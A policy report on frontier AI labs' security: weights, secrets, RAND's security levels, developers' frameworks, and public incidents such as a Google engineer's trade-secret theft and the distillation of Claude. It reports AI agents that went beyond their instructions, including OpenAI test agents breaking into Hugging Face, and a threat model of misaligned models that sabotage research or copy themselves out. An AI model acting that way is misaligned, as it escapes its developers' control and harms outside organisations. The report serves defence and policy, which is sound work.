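# AI developers' security as a national security matter, and who should assess it

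## The assets, the threats and the two questions

Frontier developers, often called labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are in the private sector, and each largely decides for itself how well to guard what it owns. Lab security is a developer's ability to prevent theft, sabotage and unauthorized action by outsiders, insiders or its own AI systems.

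That arrangement raises two questions. Should the state treat lab security as its own concern? And who should judge how good the security is?

On the first question, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must take responsibility for AI developers' security as a matter of national security. An OpenAI spokesperson used similar language in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story, calling the protection of the company's technology, data and people "a matter of national importance", though a company can say this without wanting to be inspected. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) say that government-led rules may be warranted if officials believe that frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm and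 that market incentives won't produce enough protection. If officials take a milder view of the risk, lighter arrangements may be enough.

The second question arises because outsiders can't see much of a company's security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grants that a company has good reasons to keep its security plans secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But if a theft would hurt people well beyond the company, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the dangers affects everybody, and nobody outside can correct it.

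Answering one question doesn't settle the other. The options that Mitch and colleagues lay out include a federal scheme in which the government sets the requirements and a third-party assessor checks compliance, and an industry consortium that certifies its members without a government mandate.

### What a frontier developer holds

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. RAND argues for guarding them first because a thief who copies them gets the model without having to train it. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, data and refined methods; estimates available in 2024 put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. To run the copied model, the thief needs only enough suitable hardware and the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training),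 which he may be able to infer from the weights. He also avoids any monitoring and restrictions that the developer places on its paying customers.

A thief takes weights by copying them, so the owner still has them and may not notice the theft. But a frontier model fills terabytes, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size far more easily than for a stray document. Most staff who use a model don't need to read the raw file, so the company can also give them an interface that resists copying. Still, RAND counted 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, bribery and an armed break-in. A company that publishes its weights no longer has a reason to guard its own copy.

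Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found them harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads all at once. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit in a few sentences, and an engineer can give one away over dinner. Participants in the authors' workshop pointed out that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. (Google published that one openly. It illustrates the size of such secrets and isn't a case of theft.)

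The two assets also differ in what a thief gains. Stolen weights are a finished product, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without them might still sell the method to someone better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a rival two years behind who obtained every method discovered in between would need roughly an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need to reach the same level. This is an upper bound on the savings from theft, because researchers published many of those methods and the rival could have read about them.

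Code and data come next, though code overlaps with secrets, since a training recipe is often written as code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anybody with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain the weights. Training data is less exclusive, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from brokers. Ordinary business information is also an asset. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy can learn a good deal from a company's research plans and list of partners without taking a model.

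Computing sites are the data centres where developers train and run their models. Although nobody can copy a data centre, a saboteur can stop it working. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) repeats a finding by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, that some attacks could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. The paper does not give the method behind this figure. Sites can also leak information. The paper cites another Gladstone example, an attack that reconstructs the architecture of a small model from the power consumption of the hardware running it, but does not show that this works on a frontier model.

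Finally, developers run AI agents, which are programs built on a model that use software tools to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. An agent that writes code or runs experiments inside the company has some of the access an employee would have. The company can lose control of an agent if an intruder redirects it or if it goes beyond its instructions on its own.

### Theft, sabotage and systems that exceed their limits

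Theft is a loss of confidentiality, in which someone gets weights or secrets they shouldn't have. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, complicates this because it copies some of the original's ability without touching its weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes it as an attack in which the copier captures a model's outputs, works out how it reasons and trains a different model. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the servers does little to prevent distillation, since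 the copier can use the model much as a customer does, so the developer has to detect the copier among its users.

Sabotage is damage or alteration. The target may be a power supply or, less visibly, training data, which an attacker can corrupt so that the model learns the wrong thing. The most widely used framework gives this threat less attention than theft. RAND limited its study of weights to theft, copying and mimicry, and left the integrity and availability of models to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concentrate on confidentiality. Many of the measures they recommend would hinder a saboteur too, but a developer that has shown its weights are hard to steal can score well on RAND's scale without showing that its data centre is hard to disable.

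A developer's own systems can also act outside their limits. Journalists usually call such systems rogue agents, which Mint defines as autonomous or semi-autonomous programs whose behaviour diverges from their intended purpose or safety constraints. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Defences built to keep spies out are no use against a program that starts on the inside with permissions the company gave it. A developer is the first victim when its weights are stolen, so it has a commercial reason to prevent the theft. Its self-interest is a weaker safeguard against its agents breaking into another organisation's network, because that organisation bears much of the harm.

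An insider threat is harm by someone with legitimate access, whether willing, coerced or careless. Insider threats span these categories, because an insider can steal, sabotage or loosen the controls on an agent. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed for the weights study generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The 20 who took part in the later study of algorithmic secrets rated human and organizational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. These expert judgements are consistent with each other, but a tally of actual incidents could look different.

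### Three kinds of assessment

How dangerous a model is and how well its developer can protect and contain it are separate questions, and assessors use different methods to answer each. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance in cyberattack. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In a security audit, people with access to non-public evidence check whether an organization's defences meet a stated standard.

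Evaluators test the newest model of an invented developer, Tarnwick, on practice networks. It manages only the easiest break-ins, so a thief who stole it would gain little as a hacker. Tarnwick then hires a team to spend two weeks trying to reach the weights from outside. The team sends fake emails and probes the servers but makes no progress. Tarnwick passes both tests but then fails an audit. The audit standard requires that only staff who need the training code can read it, and that the company close a contractor's account within a day of his leaving. The auditors find from the access records that every engineer can read the code and that thirty former contractors still have working passwords.

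All three results are correct. A press release saying that independent experts had tested Tarnwick's security and failed to break in would also be correct, but it would badly mislead anyone worried about insiders. If next year's model could break into well-defended corporate networks, the evaluators' verdict would change completely, even though Tarnwick's security would be the same.

Several developers have published policies that tie protective measures to a model's capabilities. A capability evaluation therefore helps decide how much protection a model needs, but it gives no evidence that the model has that protection.

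A penetration test can understate the risk from a state intelligence service, because the testers stop while the service can keep trying for years. Suppose an intruder has a one in twenty chance of success on each attempt. A single test will probably find nothing, but over twenty independent attempts the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. RAND makes the same point about its own feasibility scores, which describe a single operation.

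Auditors can examine areas that an outside intruder never reached, but they depend on the standard and on the evidence the company shows them, and they may miss a flaw that the standard doesn't mention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They use "audit" more broadly, to cover misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms as well as information security. They want auditors to examine the whole organization, because risk comes from hardware, software and management together and can arise from a model that the company has never released. The strictest scheme in Mitch and colleagues' report combines audits, in-person inspections and government penetration tests, which is sensible if each catches what the others miss.

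### The bodies that might do the judging

Three of the candidates are government bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, has an AI Security Center. A bill before Congress in 2025 would have required that center to write a security playbook for advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

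The rest are private. RAND is a nonprofit research organization whose five security levels (SL1 to SL5) grade how well weights are protected against increasingly capable attackers. Gladstone AI, founded in 2021, writes reports for officials and briefs them on AI risks; GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* described it as a four-person firm. METR is a nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works to establish independent auditing of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Brundage, belongs to it.

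### From 2022 to October 2026

Gladstone began work on an action plan for the US State Department in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, according to VentureBeat, though GZERO Media dates the commission to November. The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), became public in March 2024 with a notice that its views were not those of the government. RAND's study of model weights came out the same year.

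Gladstone published a second report in April 2025. That summer the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, and Arnold attacked the plan's light-touch approach in August. Brundage and colleagues set out their auditing proposal in January 2026, the same month a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

Executive Order 14409 followed in June 2026, the Hugging Face attack in July and the agencies' warning about distillation in September. On 4 October President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). By mid-October the task force had begun work and told the labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

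## How security against state attackers is graded

Arguments about how well a developer guards its weights usually refer to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that listed 38 ways to reach a set of weights, introduced the scale and defined each level by the attacker it should stop. A claim of SL3 therefore means that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal the weights, which is more informative to an official than a list of firewalls and certificates.

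### How RAND built the scale

Of the 32 people whom RAND interviewed, six were information-security specialists in government, six came from the security industry and two specialized in insider threats. The other 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Their involvement gave RAND a good idea of what such companies can tolerate, but it also gave people from the companies being graded a large part in drawing up the scale. Lahav himself is chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a security firm that works with AI developers, as the firm's *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions.

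The study first sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It then catalogued routes to the weights, including a route if somebody had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The study then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attacker could use the route it blocks, counting any score above 1 as feasible, and adjusted the result in further rounds of consultation.

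Four of the catalogue's nine categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software. The other four cover harder ways of reaching data (eavesdropping, or reading signals that leak from hardware), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people. Physical entry is the largest category, with seven routes, the last of which is a military takeover.

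A company has to cover all nine, because strength in one doesn't make up for a gap in another. Some routes are probably infeasible for any attacker but a state. RAND counts eight of these in the body of its study but about a dozen in the summary. Many companies may never have considered them.

### The five attackers

These are the attackers that RAND had in mind for each level. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

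| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person with their own tools, for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; an insider has far fewer resources but starts with access | $1 million |
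| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with legal cover and access to communications networks | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion |

The budgets understate what a state can do. An intelligence service can reuse tools and network access it has already paid for, so each further operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. Whether a developer needs SL5 therefore depends partly on whether some government would rank the developer's weights among its top few targets.

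RAND also defines the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker specified for its level, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the specified operations.

### One set of weights, from SL1 to SL5

Suppose Tarnwick, the invented developer from the previous section, has 1,000 employees and a new model whose weights fill one terabyte. Each level includes everything in the levels before it. RAND specifies staff, buildings and procedures more often than prices, so the dollar figure here is illustrative.

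At **SL1**, Tarnwick rents servers from a large cloud company, which already guards its buildings. Tarnwick requires a second proof of identity at login, records who opens the weights and reviews its own defences once a year. The security team can be one person, and researchers hardly notice the measures.

At **SL2**, Tarnwick stores the weights encrypted and only on servers, so researchers lose the convenience of a local copy. Employees need a physical security key to access them. Tarnwick may call the system secure only after an outside firm has tried to break in. Somebody qualified must be on call day and night, which means hiring several people or paying a contractor. Keeping weights off personal machines is a basic step, but not every developer has taken it. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. SL2 does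 not cover threats from insiders.

**SL3.** From here on Tarnwick has to assume that the attacker already has a way in, such as a job at the company or a software flaw that nobody else has found. It keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that do nothing less sensitive, and its researchers can no longer make extra copies. Even people with permission to use the weights can't read the raw file. They have three ways to work:

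- They can use functions that the security team has checked, for example one that takes in text and returns only text.
- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely in a room with no outside connections, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

RAND would admit at most 100 people to the server and 50 to the room, and would let only 20 make copies.

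In one of RAND's examples, the server lets each approved researcher take out a gigabyte of results a month. A dishonest researcher who used the whole allowance to smuggle out weights would need about 83 years to take a terabyte. RAND advises a more cautious calculation, because a thief can store each number less precisely, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful. If a tenth of the file is enough, the theft takes a little over eight years. But the same example allows 50 accounts, and an intruder who controlled them all could take that tenth in two months. RAND also suggests capping the total at less than 1 percent of the weights a year. That would prevent such a quick theft, but all of Tarnwick's researchers would have to share less than 10 gigabytes a year.

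The insider controls cover staff as well as computers. Tarnwick checks the background of every employee and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Staff also learn how to report odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of data thefts by employees who were convicted, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. A skilled outside team then attacks the system using an employee's credentials and the source code.

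RAND sets the security team at two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. For Tarnwick that is 50 people. If each costs $300,000 a year, the team costs $15 million a year before equipment, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Slower research may hurt Tarnwick more. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings read the weights directly, which breaks the SL3 rules, so Tarnwick must rebuild the tools or move the work into the isolated room.

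At **SL4**, Tarnwick builds its most important protections into hardware instead of trusting software. The weights are kept in a separate setup that one or two people can't enter without further approval, and phones and laptops stay outside. All traffic passes through simple chips that can't run arbitrary programs. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours so colleagues have time to object. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet these requirements.

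SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that runs approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how a company could use it to run a model. The chips don't yet meet the highest level's requirements. According to the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture*, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depend on a separate central processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't built to resist someone with physical access.

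At SL3 the limit on outgoing data applied to some uses of the weights, but at SL4 it applies to every connection, including customers'. RAND gives the example of a yearly limit equal to 5 percent of the size of the weights, though it says the right threshold needs more research. For Tarnwick, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four bytes for each token (a word or part of one), the site could send out roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a dozen customers at once. Tarnwick could open more sites, but each would hold another copy of the weights to guard. RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits, with some thinking them extremely useful and almost painless and others thinking them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

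SL4 requires four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. If each layer had a one in five chance of failing, an attack would get through two layers once in 25 attempts and through four layers once in 625. This calculation is valid only if the layers share no weakness, such as an administrator with the keys to all four.

At **SL5**, the model's weights stay on a network with no link to the outside world, except when the model is serving users. Nobody enters the facility alone. Tarnwick writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and checks key hardware by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component does what its design specifies. Protection must equal what the US government requires for its most restricted secrets, with eight independent layers of security. If the service breaks down,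 engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, so customers have to wait. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could reach SL5, that the missing measures might take about five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

### What others have built on the scale

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, hosts the main effort to make SL5 practical. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The taskforce's stated mission is to make it possible, at some point in the coming years, for a developer to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

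The SL5 Task Force published its first product, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in March and updated it in June. Its 43 controls adapt the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The standard is at version 0.1 and concentrates on buildings, hardware and workforce, which a company must plan years ahead if it wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer that met all 43 controls would still need to do more to reach SL5.

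The standard also protects more than RAND's original scale did. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* includes research and software as well as weights among the protected assets, and its aims include keeping them unaltered and available. The group treats a misaligned or compromised model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider. However, each company decides which of its models need SL5, so a company that set the threshold high enough could meet the standard without applying it to any model.

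RAND has become more hopeful about one part of the problem. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites for running models that have already finished training, and concludes that a company could build one today with proven technology. The design relies on formal verification and on data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. It also requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry, so the paper recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is consistent with the Task Force's later date, because a site that only runs finished models can do without the constant code changes that research requires. The proposal is still on paper, and the next step is detailed design and prototyping.

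Companies are building ordinary data centres very fast. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that these are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that some protections are cheaper to add during construction, or can only be added then. Two gap analyses from 2026 cover similar topics: the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* and NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort, with government involvement, to reach the top level.

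### What the developers undertake to do

The developers' own policies promised much less than SL5 in their 2025 editions. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

The "ASL-3" security standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's own safety levels and is different from RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders as senior as a leading researcher, so Anthropic's standard fell short of it on that point. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker, but made no such claim about states.

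Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels by name. It recommended protection in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. These were targets, not a description of the company's defences at the time, and none reached SL5.

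OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed security controls for models in its "High" risk category. It did not yet include a security standard for the higher "Critical" category, and OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had one. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could use the second condition to justify leaving a security gap open by arguing that closing it would cost too much.

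### Weaknesses of the scale

A developer can protect its model weights well but its algorithmic secrets poorly, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel scale for secrets, with five levels and 44 routes of attack. It builds on the scale for weights, but a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its secrets, so a claim of "SL4" is ambiguous unless the company names the asset.

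Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the fourth and fifth levels, this means shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and conversation. They expect these measures to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock up a file without changing how everyone talks to each other.

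The scale is also least certain at its top two levels, which cover state attackers. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few tens at most. Better evidence is hard to get. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the known cases probably understate the threat.

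RAND also assumed a foreign thief acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its domestic powers against the company.

The attacker classes may also become outdated quickly. RAND measured them in people, months and dollars, and assessed what each could do in 2024. Nevo now warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If ten criminals with good AI agents can do the work of 100 specialists, defences built to stop SL3 attackers will face attackers closer to SL4, even though the attackers' budget hasn't changed.

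Nobody certifies which security level a developer has reached. RAND offered its lists of measures as a rough guide and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that announces it has reached SL3 is relying on its own assessment, and another company could reach a different conclusion from the same list.

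## The public record of thefts, leaks and break-ins

Outsiders have no certificate to go by, so they have to judge developers' security partly by its past failures. Only a few of these are public, and the strength of the evidence varies. One case went through an 11-day jury trial, while the evidence for another is mostly the victim's own announcement.

| Case | Standing of the claim | What the intruder reached | Public since |
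|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Theft proven in court, with appeals under way | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | March 2024 |
| Hacker at OpenAI, 2023 | Admitted by the company, with details from anonymous sources | Staff discussions of new technology | July 2024 |
| Distillation of Claude | Alleged by Anthropic; US agencies later issued a similar warning | The model's outputs | February 2026 |
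| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Admitted by the company | Another company's systems | July 2026 |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Charged; the defendant pleads not guilty | Conversations in a meeting room | October 2026 |

### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its custom network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The list doesn't include model weights. A rival with these pages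 would still have to build the supercomputer and train a model on it, but would know much more about how to build it.

The original indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes Ding's method. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He uploaded more than 500 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

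Google took reasonable care by ordinary standards. It had guards, badge readers, two-step logins and software that monitored certain data transfers. It restricted the most sensitive files to people whose work required them, including Ding. It also compared where employees used their badges with where they logged in. While Ding was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be at the office.

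Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first of them. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. The indictment became public two months later.

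An external penetration test would have missed this weakness, because Ding had a legitimate login. An auditor with a checklist might have missed it too, since Google had most of the controls a checklist would mention. The exercise RAND asks for at SL3 would have had a better chance of finding it, because it starts from an employee's credentials and pasting text into a notes application is a simple technique. An auditor could also have asked how often anyone reviewed the logs, which contained the evidence.

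In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Timing seems to have hurt the prosecution. One of its exhibits was Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China catch up in computing power, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads in question.

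Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" but on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Mint puts at $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

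The US government has nevertheless continued to treat the case as more than a private theft. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four firms connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors had alleged in 2024 that Ding signed over 7 percent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. The sanctions are based on the department's own judgement and don't provide the proof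 of intent that Chhabria found missing.

### Two leaks of conversation at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but not the public or the FBI. The breach became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it in an article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

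The details come from two people who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed an incident and said the company had dealt with it, so the break-in counts as admitted, though the company hasn't confirmed every detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to protect its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later fired him. He called the dismissal politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to it and disputed his description of its security.

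According to the same two people, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual without known ties to a foreign government. A company can check what information was taken, but the FBI is better equipped to judge who was behind an intrusion. The executives used their own judgement about the hacker as a reason not to treat the break-in as a national security matter.

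In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum but did not reach its model weights. An audit that covered only the protection of weights could still have given the company good marks. An assessor would have had to treat the forum as a place where the company keeps secrets to find the weakness.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder in an executive conference room, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. It was installed on about 28 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and the case became public four days later. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which has a maximum sentence of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

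Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* summarizes the complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one after the device was found. The new camera recorded him entering and checking behind the television. Before his arrest, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

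Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors later added that his computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings throughout September. They also said he had uploaded some of the files to Dropbox and used AI to make transcripts. If that is correct, the recording went on for weeks, and OpenAI took longer to detect it than the two days between installation and discovery suggest.

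The charge against Alfozan, a Saudi national, does not involve espionage. Prosecutors first argued that he should stay in jail before trial because he was a danger to national security. They told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. In November they told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. They still maintained that his computer contained trade-secret material. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence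 Force, has cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored.

An outside assessor could have spotted this weakness by walking round the building. The room was used for confidential discussions of research and product plans, but it had no camera, and someone without permission could apparently get in. A search for hidden devices while the recorder was in place would have had a fair chance of finding it.

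OpenAI never called the FBI about the 2023 incident, and the public learned of it more than a year later. In 2026 the company called the FBI, and the public learned of the device 13 days after its discovery. OpenAI may have become more open, but it also had less choice, because an arrest leads to a court filing that reporters can read.

### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which violated the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the accusation the same day.

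Anthropic competes with those it accuses, and no court has tested its figures. The warning that US agencies issued in September makes the general claim more credible, but it isn't a legal finding. Distillation is also a normal technique. Anthropic acknowledges that developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and its complaint is about who used it in this case and under what names.

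The number of exchanges measures how hard the copiers tried, but not how much ability they gained. That would depend on what they asked and how good their own models already were.

The low volume per account helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to see. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. If a campaign lasted two months, each account would have sent an average of about 11 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might. The developer has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking customers are acting together. An assessor could test this by opening a batch of accounts under false names, sending coordinated requests and measuring how long the developer took to close them.

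### Failures of containment

Access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face that July were failures to contain AI systems.

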